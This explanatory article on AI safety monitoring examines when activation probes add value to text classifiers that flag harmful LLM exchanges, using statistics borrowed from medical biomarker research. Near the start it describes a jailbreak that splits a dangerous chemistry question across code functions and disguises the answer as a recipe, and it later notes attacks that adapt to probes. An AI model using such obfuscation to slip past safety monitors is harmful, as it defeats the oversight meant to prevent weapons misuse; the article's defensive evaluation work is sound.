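# When activation-based safety monitors are worth adding to text classifiers

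## Two kinds of monitor and three ways a new one can help

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public want to know when someone uses one to make a poison or break into a network. They train the models to refuse, but attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusals. So developers add monitors, separate systems that score each exchange between user and model. When the score is high, a monitor can block the exchange or pass it on for a closer look.

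Most monitors are text classifiers. A text classifier is usually another language model, often a smaller one, trained or instructed to judge whether text is harmful. Engineers call it a black-box monitor because it needs nothing from inside the model it monitors. An activation probe is a white-box monitor, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes for every token at each of its layers as it processes text.

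### One exchange, four monitors

Suppose a user pastes in a program whose functions each return a piece of a question about how to make a dangerous chemical. The user tells the model to assemble the question silently and to call the reagents food flavourings in its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks built from these two tricks, splitting up the question and disguising the answer. The attacks got past an earlier generation of safeguards at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

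An input classifier reads the prompt, which here is a dull piece of code. An output classifier reads the reply as the model generates it and can cut it off midway, but this reply looks like a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence consisting of these two classifiers. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and reply together, in this case the code and the odd recipe. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query, though the counts were small (13 against 2).

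The probe reads none of this text. It takes the activations that the guarded model computes anyway while it works through the code and writes the reply. To answer the hidden question the model has to work out what the question is, and the hope is that this leaves a trace which a simple classifier can pick up even where the words look innocent. The simplest version is the linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

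Here $x$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes about 0.95. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled exchanges through the model, records the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones low. The developer must then combine the token scores into one score for the whole text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this for Google's Gemini models. Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt, which is one reason the paper tests taking the highest token score instead.

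A probe needs the model's activations, which only someone who runs the model has. A firm that buys access to a model over the internet gets text back, so it can run any text classifier but not a probe. A probe's weights also fit only one model, because the same position in another model's list of activations represents something else. But a probe needs very little extra compute, because the guarded model has already done most of the computation.

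A model's activations are computed from its input text, including any hidden instructions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this fact to prove that an ideal classifier with all of that text could never do worse than an ideal classifier with only the activations. Real classifiers are not ideal, and a small probe may easily find something that a text classifier would need far more data or computing to find. The evidence so far on whether probes do this is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work in which probes matched or beat text monitors at detecting dishonest answers to unsafe requests, and other work in which white-box methods did not help an AI agent audit models for misalignment.

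### What the accuracy figures mean

Both kinds of monitor usually produce a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every exchange that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

The AUC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is mostly called AUROC in machine-learning papers and often the C-statistic in medical papers.

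A deployed monitor runs at a single threshold, and a good AUC does not guarantee good performance there. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an AI agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction would carry it out. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. In a less extreme example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*). Their probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, but at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best text monitor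 caught 55%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of all exchanges that score 0.2, about a fifth should turn out harmful. A monitor can rank well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every score leaves the AUC where it was. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this when they wanted to send their probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. Because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, they chose the cases nearest its median score and not those nearest 0.5. (Engineers also say "calibrate" when they mean choosing a threshold to hit a target flag rate, which is a different thing.)

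A monitor's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. A rate of one exchange in 10,000 is realistic for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% some sign of suicidal thinking. At that rate of one in 10,000, a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 harmless exchanges, or 111 for every real catch. If the monitor blocks what it flags, about ten thousand innocent users get a refusal. If people review the flags at five minutes each, they need about 840 hours to find the 90 cases. Better recall hardly helps, because even with perfect recall only about 1% of flags would be correct. At 90% recall, the false positive rate would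 have to fall to about 0.009% for half the flags to be correct.

The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. The same monitor looks very different as $\pi$ changes:

| Harmful share of traffic | Harmful exchanges flagged, per million | Harmless exchanges flagged, per million | Precision |
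|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 64.7% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Most published tests fall near the top of this table. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. At an assumed 2% attack rate, their own detector, which had an AUC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. Balanced test sets are fine for measuring recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the base rate. Precision does depend on it, so precision measured on a balanced set can mislead readers who apply it to live traffic.

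How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what happens when a monitor flags an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier system's refusal rate of 0.38% was high enough to limit its use, and that their newer one refuses 0.05% of traffic. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second monitor, a false alarm does much less harm, and a false positive rate well above 1% may be acceptable.

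### Association is not added value

Cardiologists have spent decades on a similar problem: whether a new biomarker (a measurable substance or sign in the body) is worth measuring when a doctor already has a patient's risk score. European guidelines use a score called SCORE2, which estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Researchers keep finding biomarkers that are higher in people who later fall ill, but a doctor who has the score may not need them.

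Schæffer, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024), in *Coronary artery calcification score and 19 biomarkers on cardiovascular events*, followed 1,211 middle-aged Danes for ten years, during which 92 had a cardiovascular event. The quarter with the most C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had 2.3 times the risk, even after adjustment for the usual risk factors. But none of the 19 biomarkers, including C-reactive protein, improved the SCORE2 risk model's AUC of 0.67 when added on its own. Adding a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries raised it to 0.72.

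With only 92 events, a study can easily miss a small gain. *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction* (Ritchie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covered 297,463 people and 8,919 cases, and found that 66 of 277 biomarkers improved prediction when added to SCORE2. The best of them added 0.006 to the C-statistic. Adding eleven clinical biomarkers, a set of metabolic scores and a set of genetic scores together raised it from 0.719 to 0.743, which by the study's modelling would prevent many more heart attacks and strokes. New markers can help, but one at a time they mostly help very little. *Severity of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease is Associated With Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that adding the severity of liver disease to standard risk factors raised the C-statistic from 0.7228 to 0.7232, a statistically significant gain.

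One reason is that a marker with a seemingly strong link to a disease can still be poor at telling the sick from the healthy. If a marker has an odds ratio of 10, the odds of having it are ten times higher among the sick than among the healthy. When 80% of the sick have it, their odds are 4 to 1. The odds among the healthy are then 0.4 to 1, so 29% of them have it too, as *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* calculates. By the same arithmetic, a monitor with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% needs an odds ratio of about 4,000.

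The other reason is overlap, which probably matters more for probes. Suppose a text classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful exchanges and a probe catches 70. If their misses are unrelated, flagging whatever either one flags catches 94. If the probe's 70 are all among the text classifier's 80, the pair still catches 80, and the probe adds only false alarms. Testing the probe alone can't distinguish these cases, because its recall is 70% in both. In simulations, Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, found that a second test with worse recall and more false positives than the first still added something, but that the gain shrank when the two tests tended to err on the same patients. A probe that performs worse than a text classifier can therefore still be worth adding, while one that performs equally well can be worthless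 if it catches the same exchanges. The usual measure of what a monitor adds is incremental AUC, the AUC of the baseline and new monitor combined minus the AUC of the baseline alone. A paper that reports only a probe's own AUC, even one of 0.95, shows that the probe's scores are associated with harm, but not how much the probe would add to the baseline.

### Replacement, triage and add-on

What counts as added value also depends on the new monitor's role. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, distinguish three roles that a new diagnostic test can play alongside existing ones and argue that each needs its own kind of study.

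In replacement, the new test takes over from the old. Magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography, an X-ray method, for spinal cord injuries because it gave more detail, was simpler and used no radiation. Here, replacement would mean that a developer switches off the text classifier and lets the probe decide. To justify that, the developer has to run both monitors on the same exchanges, check them against the same verdicts, and compare them at the false positive rate they will have in use. McKenzie and colleagues made a comparison of this sort, and on detection alone the probe did worse, at 43% against 55%.

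A triage test is used before the existing test to determine who needs it. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, are a short checklist, and a patient who tests negative on them can skip the X-ray. The rules are less accurate than an X-ray, but they don't have to match it. In a cascade, a probe does triage by scoring all traffic and passing only the suspicious exchanges to a text classifier. If the text classifier's threshold is unchanged and its verdict is final, the cascade cannot catch anything that the text classifier alone would have missed. The benefit is a lower running cost, so an evaluation should measure how much work the probe saves and how many harmful exchanges it fails to pass on. Bossuyt and colleagues describe a way to measure these missed exchanges that requires less checking, which is to verify only the cases that the triage test clears and the existing test flags. To find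 these cases, a lab can run the text classifier on all traffic for a while, or on a random sample.

Add-on tests are meant to improve detection. For example, doctors staging a cancer may add positron emission tomography, an expensive scan, when ultrasound and computed tomography have found no distant spread. A probe is an add-on when its score can change the verdict on an exchange that the text classifier has already judged, for instance in an ensemble that averages the two scores. Its value depends on how many harmful exchanges it flags that the text classifier cleared, and on how many new false alarms it raises. High recall on a general collection of attacks is weak evidence of that value, because the text classifier may already stop most of them.

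An added monitor can catch more cases or remove false alarms, depending on how its results are combined with the classifier's. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* sets out the two simplest rules for combining tests. An OR rule needs only one positive result, which raises both recall and false positives. An AND rule requires every test to be positive, which removes false alarms but misses some real cases. The paper suggests that researchers consider dropping one of two tests if their results correlate strongly.

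One probe can serve two of these purposes. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production, the probe screens all traffic, and its score also counts in the final decision on the traffic it escalates. A probe used this way needs evidence that it works for both purposes.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

A monitor's recall is measured on the attacks that existed when it was tested. Attackers change their methods once a defence starts to work, so the measured recall probably overstates the share of later attacks the monitor will catch. Kramár and colleagues say that their improved probes do not much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to them. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one tested adaptive attackers.

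The second weakness is that hardly anyone learns which exchanges were harmful. Schæffer and colleagues could look up every stroke and heart attack in Danish national registers, but no register lists the people who got help with a weapon from a chatbot, and exchanges that no monitor flags mostly go unread. Researchers instead use labels from other language models. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label their test data and discarded the ambiguous cases, though their own spot checks mostly agreed with its labels. Human experts are an imperfect standard too, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

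Some diseases, such as latent tuberculosis, also have no definitive test, and Ling and colleagues show how to estimate a new test's added value anyway. Two yes-or-no tests give four combinations of results, which provide only three independent numbers because their proportions sum to one. There are five unknowns: how common the infection is, and each test's recall and false positive rate. The statistician therefore needs outside knowledge about at least two of them. If the tests may tend to err on the same patients, there are seven unknowns. For a probe and a text classifier, the amount of shared error is exactly what is in dispute.

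Labels from a text-reading model also bias the comparison against probes. A harmful exchange that no text reader recognises is labelled harmless, so a probe that flags it is scored as raising a false positive. This matters most when judging a probe as an add-on, because its whole value lies in catching such exchanges. It matters much less for triage, where the developer mainly needs to know how many of the exchanges caught by the text classifier the probe would miss.

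## What incremental AUC measures and what it hides

To calculate incremental AUC, a developer needs labelled exchanges scored by both the existing text classifier and the new probe. The developer splits them into a fitting set and a test set. Neither set should include the probe's training data, because a probe does unrealistically well on examples it has already seen and would get too much weight when the scores are combined.

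On the fitting set, the developer fits two logistic regressions, which turn scores into probabilities of harm. One uses only the text classifier's score, $X$. The other also uses the probe's score, $Y$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_0 + a_1X \qquad\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1X + b_2Y$$

The developer then freezes both models, runs them on the test set, and subtracts the first model's AUC from the second's. Statisticians call these models nested because setting $b_2$ to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one.

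Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, compare models for predicting which patients have a narrowed kidney artery. Confirming the condition requires a risky procedure, so doctors want to use it only on likely cases. Among 284 patients, 67 of whom had the condition, a baseline score based on age, body mass index and a sound that doctors listen for in the abdomen had an AUC of 0.78. Adding a blood test for creatinine raised the AUC to 0.82, an incremental AUC of 0.04 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.08. Pepe and colleagues fitted and compared the two regressions on the same 284 patients, which can overstate the larger model's advantage. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, says this bias may be small with one added marker but grows when researchers try out many variables. On fresh data the bias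 disappears, and the increment can be negative. When Kerr (2023), in *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Risk Models*, added a marker of pure noise to simulated models, their AUC fell on average.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) point out in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* that to measure a new marker's added value, researchers must compare the old model with the old model plus the marker, not with the marker alone.

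### The gain from a second score

How much a probe adds depends on its own strength and on how closely its scores follow the text classifier's. If the scores are normally distributed, a short formula gives the gain. Scale both scores so that harmless exchanges average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose harmful exchanges have the same spread but average $d_1$ on the text classifier and $d_2$ on the probe. These two numbers are the monitors' separations. Now draw one harmful and one harmless exchange at random. The difference between their scores on a monitor with separation $d$ is normal with mean $d$ and variance 2, so the harmful one scores higher with probability

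$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, use the same relation for any number of markers in a linear model.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores within each class, meaning among harmless exchanges alone and among harmful ones alone. If $\rho$ isn't zero, the text classifier's score partly predicts the probe's. Subtracting the predictable part leaves a remainder, $Y - \rho X$, which is independent of $X$ within each class. On this remainder, the harmful and harmless averages differ by $d_2 - \rho d_1$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The best combination of two independent scores has a squared separation equal to the sum of their squared separations, so

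$$d^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2-\rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second term in the middle expression is what the probe adds.

Take a text classifier with an AUC of 0.95 and a probe with an AUC of 0.90. Working backwards from the AUCs gives $d_1 = 2.33$ and $d_2 = 1.81$. A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, so the text classifier catches 50% of harmful exchanges and the probe alone catches 30%. Together they do this well:

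| Correlation within each class | Combined AUC | Incremental AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.993 | 0.043 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.981 | 0.031 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.967 | 0.017 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | 0.008 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.951 | 0.001 | 51% |
| 0.78 | 0.950 | 0.000 | 50% |

With uncorrelated scores, the developer could also keep recall at 50% and cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.16%. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, false alarms would fall from about 10,000 to about 1,600 per million exchanges, and the developer would still catch 50 of the 100 harmful ones.

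The gain vanishes when the correlation $\rho$ equals $d_2/d_1$, here 0.78, because the probe's score is then 0.78 times the text classifier's score plus noise. Depending on the correlation, the same probe can raise recall by 23 percentage points or not at all. The correlation has to be measured on real traffic, and it probably varies a lot between probes and between kinds of harm.

A probe that is useless alone can still improve the combined monitor. Suppose the probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the text classifier. By the formula, the combined AUC is 0.971 and recall is 64%, better than with the 0.90 probe at the same correlation. This could happen if the text classifier gave high scores to any talk of chemicals, and the probe detected only talk of chemicals, which was equally common in harmful and harmless exchanges. The regression would give the probe a negative weight,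 and subtracting its score would remove some of the text classifier's noise. Course material from SISCR (2017), a summer school in statistics at the University of Washington, includes an example of a marker that has no predictive power of its own but still improves a model.

Medical researchers have found that correlation matters about as much as the formula suggests. *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* adds simulated markers to a heart-disease model built on data from 8,491 people. Markers positively correlated with the standard risk factors raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.024, uncorrelated ones by 0.003 to 0.051, and negatively correlated ones by 0.026 to 0.101. *Further insight into the incremental value of new markers* (2012) criticises a set of benchmarks for considering only markers that are independent of the baseline within each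 class, since correlated markers can produce much larger gains.

Real monitor scores are rarely normal with equal spread. Recall at a 1% false positive rate also depends on the far tail of the harmless scores, where a normal curve may fit badly, so the table is an illustration and can't replace a test. The correlation may also differ between the classes. *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) considers markers that correlate strongly with the standard one in only one class. Based on its results, the paper advises against choosing markers only by how well each performs alone, though it warns that a broader search requires large studies.

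### Why the number is usually small

The oldest complaint about incremental AUC is that it hardly changes when the baseline is already good. Vickers and colleagues quote an earlier article in which Cook calls the AUC "insensitive" and warns that it can lead researchers to discard important risk factors. This complaint led other statisticians to propose the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which turned out to have worse problems.

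The complaint has some merit, because small differences in AUC near the top of the scale can correspond to useful differences in recall. Chen and colleagues simulated a marker with a separation of 0.6, which gives it an AUC of 0.66 on its own. Adding it to fifteen others with a joint AUC of 0.841 raised the AUC to 0.861. Adding the same marker to the text classifier in the example above would raise the AUC from 0.95 to only 0.955, assuming the two are uncorrelated. The second gain in AUC is a quarter as large, but recall at a 1% false positive rate rises by about three percentage points in both cases, from 18% to 21% for the set of markers and from 50% to 53% for the text classifier.

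Kerr defends the AUC against this charge, arguing that an increase of 0.02 is large and that a model that already predicts fairly well is hard to improve by any measure. A small increase may mean that the new marker adds little. One of Kerr's examples is the Nottingham index, an old breast cancer score that uses only the size and grade of the tumour and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Researchers have repeatedly tried to improve it by adding age, hormone receptors and other predictors, but the extended versions have not done better in independent populations. A developer whose probe adds 0.001 to the AUC should therefore suspect the probe before the metric, and check recall at the operating threshold to see whether the probe helps.

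Kerr nonetheless advises against relying on the AUC because it is not clinically meaningful, so nobody can say whether an increase of 0.02 is enough. For monitors, much of the problem is that the AUC covers every threshold. It equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. If a probe raised recall by 20 percentage points at every rate below 1% and changed nothing elsewhere, the AUC would rise by 0.002. A probe that raised recall by 5 points only at rates between 20% and 60% would add 0.02, ten times as much, but a developer who blocks flagged traffic couldn't use that gain without blocking at least 20% of harmless traffic.

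The AUC also depends only on how a model ranks cases. Cook notes that a new model can change the ranking by reordering many low-risk people without changing the estimates for people near a treatment decision. Large changes in estimated risk can also leave the ranking almost unchanged. The AUC doesn't reflect the base rate or how harmful a miss or a false alarm is.

### Testing whether a gain is real

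An incremental AUC of 0.01 could be due to chance. The usual check is DeLong's test, which divides the difference between two AUCs by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Medical researchers have often applied it to nested models that they fitted and tested on the same patients, but the test is badly unreliable in that setting.

Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients in which the new marker was pure noise. A test at the 5% significance level should give a false positive in 5% of such studies, but DeLong's test did so in at most 0.6%. Because the test is so conservative, it also misses real gains. When the new marker and the old one were independent and each had an AUC of about 0.58, a likelihood-ratio test detected the improvement in about 90% of the simulated studies and DeLong's test in 36%. In a prostate cancer study that Vickers and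 colleagues cite, body mass index was a significant predictor (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) found two causes. First, in any one sample, a noise marker is as likely to correlate negatively with the outcome as positively. The regression fits the sign to the sample, so the AUC rises in about 80% of samples, while the test assumes 50%. Second, the fitted scores all share the same estimated weights, so they are not independent of one another and the test's standard error is wrong. In one simulation, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23 instead of 0 and 1, so it hardly ever reached 1.96, the cutoff for significance. Doubling the sample size did not help.

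Cook cites a more basic result by Demler and colleagues, that the difference in AUC isn't normally distributed when the new marker is useless. The best weight for such a marker is zero, where the AUC peaks. Near that peak, a small error in the weight changes the AUC only in proportion to the square of the error, and squared errors aren't normally distributed. Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, derived the correct distribution for models whose weights maximise the AUC. It is a weighted sum of chi-square variables (squares of standard normal variables).

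The likelihood-ratio test avoids all this. The likelihood is the probability that a fitted model gives to the labels that actually occurred. The test statistic is

$$2(\log L_{\text{larger}} - \log L_{\text{baseline}})$$

and with one added score, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the log-likelihoods are −300 and −296.5, for example, the statistic is 7 and p is about 0.008.

This test checks whether the probe's score adds information to the baseline, not whether it raises the AUC, but Pepe and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent. Flagging the exchanges with the highest true risk, given both scores, yields the best possible recall at every false positive rate, so the recall curve for both scores never falls below the baseline's. If the areas under the two curves are equal, the curves must coincide everywhere, and the risk given both scores must equal the risk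 given the baseline alone. A probe that carries any information beyond the baseline therefore raises the ideal AUC, which makes a second test of the AUC redundant.

The likelihood-ratio test gives too many false positives in small samples. Chen and colleagues, testing a sixteenth marker on 30 cases and 60 controls, found a false-positive rate of 10% instead of the intended 5%, but with 480 of each it was close to 5%. A badly specified baseline is a subtler risk. If harm rises steeply only at the top of the text classifier's range and the regression fits a gentle slope, a probe that largely repeats the text classifier's score can look significant because it compensates for the poor fit. Including a nonlinear term for the text classifier's score in the baseline regression should mostly prevent this.

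Statisticians disagree about whether held-out data makes DeLong's test valid. Chen and colleagues consider the test sound for two frozen models on an independent test set. Seshan and colleagues call it invalid even there, because a useless marker almost never gets a weight of exactly zero. The larger model therefore contains a little added noise, and its true AUC is slightly lower than the baseline's, so "the marker has no information" and "the AUCs are equal" are different hypotheses. In their simulations with held-out data, the test's false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9%. Both groups are right, but about different questions. Seshan and colleagues ask whether a marker contains information, which matters early in research. A lab about to deploy a particular frozen combination wants to know whether it beats the present system, and DeLong's test on held-out data answers that.

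Even a statistically significant gain in AUC may be too small to matter. Heller and colleagues studied 206 candidates for pancreatic cyst surgery. Recent weight loss helped predict which cysts were dangerous (p = 0.006), and adding it raised the AUC from 0.794 to 0.813. The p-value shows that weight loss carries information, but not whether a gain of 0.019 is worth having. Heller and colleagues recommend a confidence interval for the gain, which can be weighed against the marker's expense and potential harm, and would accept a smaller gain from an inexpensive, harmless marker. That standard favors probes, which take little compute to run. Pepe and colleagues suggest that anyone who does test performance should test against a minimum worthwhile gain rather than zero. A lab would then have to decide beforehand how much improvement justifies a second monitor.

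### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A lab that knows roughly what false-alarm rate it can tolerate can report recall at that rate instead of averaging across rates. It sets separate thresholds for the baseline and the combined system so that each flags, say, 1% of harmless exchanges, then compares the shares of harmful exchanges they catch. The rates need to match because otherwise some or all of the gain may come from flagging more exchanges overall.

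In the example with a correlation of 0.5, recall rises from 50% to 55%, so the lab catches five more of every 100 harmful exchanges for the same number of refusals or hours of review. A manager would learn little from hearing that AUC rises by 0.008. A lab with a recall target can instead compare false-positive rates at that recall, as Pepe and colleagues do for the kidney patients. To catch 80% of the cases, doctors using the baseline would have to send 44% of healthy patients for the risky procedure. Adding creatinine to the model lowers that to 31%.

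The rate should suit the monitor's job, perhaps 0.1% for a system that blocks traffic and 5% or 10% for a probe that only selects inputs for a second monitor. Early in a project, when nobody knows the threshold, AUC is a reasonable way to choose among candidate probes because it uses the whole ranking and so tends to vary less from sample to sample.

That stability is the main thing a lab gives up. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful exchanges, and adding the probe catches ten that were missed before but misses five that were caught. Recall rises by 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +12.5. With 1,000 harmful exchanges and the same proportions, it runs from about 2.6 to 7.4. The lab needs even more harmless exchanges. With 1,000 of them, a threshold set to flag 1% depends on the ten highest scores, so a few unusual exchanges can shift it. At the 0.05% refusal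 rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their production system, the lab would need 20,000 harmless exchanges to expect just ten false alarms.

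## Net reclassification improvement and why statisticians distrust it

By the mid-2000s, heart researchers had many new risk markers, but hardly any raised the AUC by much. Some researchers waited for better markers, while others looked for a better measure. In *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008) proposed two measures, the net reclassification improvement (NRI) and the integrated discrimination improvement. The NRI caught on quickly and had more than 1,200 citations by June 2013. By then statisticians had also found that the NRI could be significant even when the added markers were random numbers.

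### Counting moves between risk groups

Doctors often choose a treatment by risk group, so a new marker matters most to the patients it moves from one group to another. Pencina and colleagues cite a study of women that added two predictors, a parent's heart attack and C-reactive protein, to a risk model. The additions raised the AUC only from 0.805 to 0.808 but moved about 30% of the women to a different risk group.

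That 30% is less impressive than it sounds, because a move can be wrong. Suppose a new model moves 100 people from the group with a 10–20% risk to the group above 20%, and 25 of them fall ill. The observed rate of 25% fits the new group, but the 75 who stayed well were better placed before. Pencina and colleagues therefore count the people who fall ill separately from those who don't. For a monitor, the formula is

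$$\text{NRI} = \big[P(\text{up}\mid\text{harmful}) - P(\text{down}\mid\text{harmful})\big] + \big[P(\text{down}\mid\text{harmless}) - P(\text{up}\mid\text{harmless})\big]$$

where "up" means that the new model puts an exchange in a higher risk category than the old one did. The result can range from −2 to 2. It isn't a proportion of anything, although people often read it as one.

Pencina and colleagues tried the measure on 3,264 people in the Framingham Heart Study, using three categories of ten-year risk: below 6%, 6–20% and above 20%. They compared models with and without HDL cholesterol. Of the 183 people who developed heart disease, 29 moved up a category when HDL was added and 7 moved down, a net gain of 12%. Of the 3,081 who didn't, 173 moved up and 174 moved down. The NRI was 0.121 and highly significant. The AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not significant by DeLong's test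 (p = 0.092).

The NRI appeared to detect something that the AUC missed because the change in AUC was assessed with DeLong's test, which is unreliable for nested models. The regression had already shown that HDL was a strong predictor (p < 0.0001). Pencina and colleagues also report the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, and their values imply a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 19, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

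### What the sum hides

Suppose a text classifier screens a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a lab adds a probe. The table compares the flags before and after.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before and after | 55 | 4,500 |
| Newly flagged | 15 | 2,000 |
| No longer flagged | 5 | 500 |
| Never flagged | 25 | 992,900 |

The NRI is

$$\frac{15-5}{100} + \frac{500-2{,}000}{999{,}900} = 0.10 - 0.0015 \approx 0.10$$

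With only two categories, flagged and not flagged, the half of the formula for harmful examples is the change in recall, which rose here from 60% to 70%. The half for harmless examples is the decrease in the false positive rate, which is negative here because the rate rose from 0.50% to 0.65%.

The lab's NRI of +0.10 reflects ten more catches and 1,500 more false alarms, or 150 for each extra catch. At five minutes per flag, each extra catch takes twelve and a half hours of review. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a biological weapon and not if it is spam. In either case the false alarms barely lower the NRI, so the score looks like a ten-point gain in recall with no extra review. A probe that added the same ten catches with no false alarms would score 0.100, and one that added 10,000 false alarms would score 0.090.

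The formula has one half for harmful exchanges and one for harmless exchanges, and it divides each half by the size of its own group. One harmful exchange is 1% of its group, while 1% of the harmless group is 9,999 exchanges. Adding the halves therefore treats a miss as 9,999 times worse than a false alarm, a weight set by how rare harm is rather than chosen by the lab.

Some medical researchers tried to fix this with an "absolute" NRI, which counts every correct move as +1 and every wrong one as −1, then divides the total by the whole population. In the example it is −0.0015, which reverses the conclusion. But this version treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, object that equal weights make sense only if doctors treat at a predicted risk of 50%. At the 7.5% threshold in American cholesterol guidelines,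 they calculate, a change in recall should count 12.3 times as much as an equal change in the false positive rate. They are right about the absolute version, but their argument also counts against the original NRI, whose weighting depends on how common the disease is, not on the treatment.

Adding more categories makes the sum even harder to interpret. A lab might allow low-scoring exchanges, send middling ones to a reviewer and block the rest. If an innocent user moves from "allow" to "review" or from "allow" to "block", the NRI counts one upward move in either case, although a review may take a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a block denies the user an answer.

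### The versions without categories

The choice of categories is somewhat arbitrary, as Pencina and colleagues concede, and it can change the result. *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers* (Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg, 2011) recommends a category-free version as more objective and easier to compare across studies. The formula is the same, but any change in the predicted probability, however small, now counts as a move up or down. A harmless exchange whose probability drops from 0.00002 to 0.00001 counts as much as one that drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Nearly all live traffic is harmless exchanges with tiny probabilities, so for a monitor the harmless half of the formula would mostly count changes that affect no decision.

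The category-free NRI also fails to show how much a new monitor adds to the existing one, which is what matters here. The probe from the previous section has an AUC of 0.90, normal scores and no correlation with the text classifier within either class. In a correctly fitted combination, adding the probe raises an exchange's estimated probability of harm whenever its probe score is above the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages, regardless of its text classifier score. That happens for 82% of harmful exchanges and 18% of harmless ones, so the NRI is 1.27. It is the same whether the text classifier has an AUC of 0.60, which the probe raises to 0.90, or an AUC of 0.99, which the probe raises by only 0.006.

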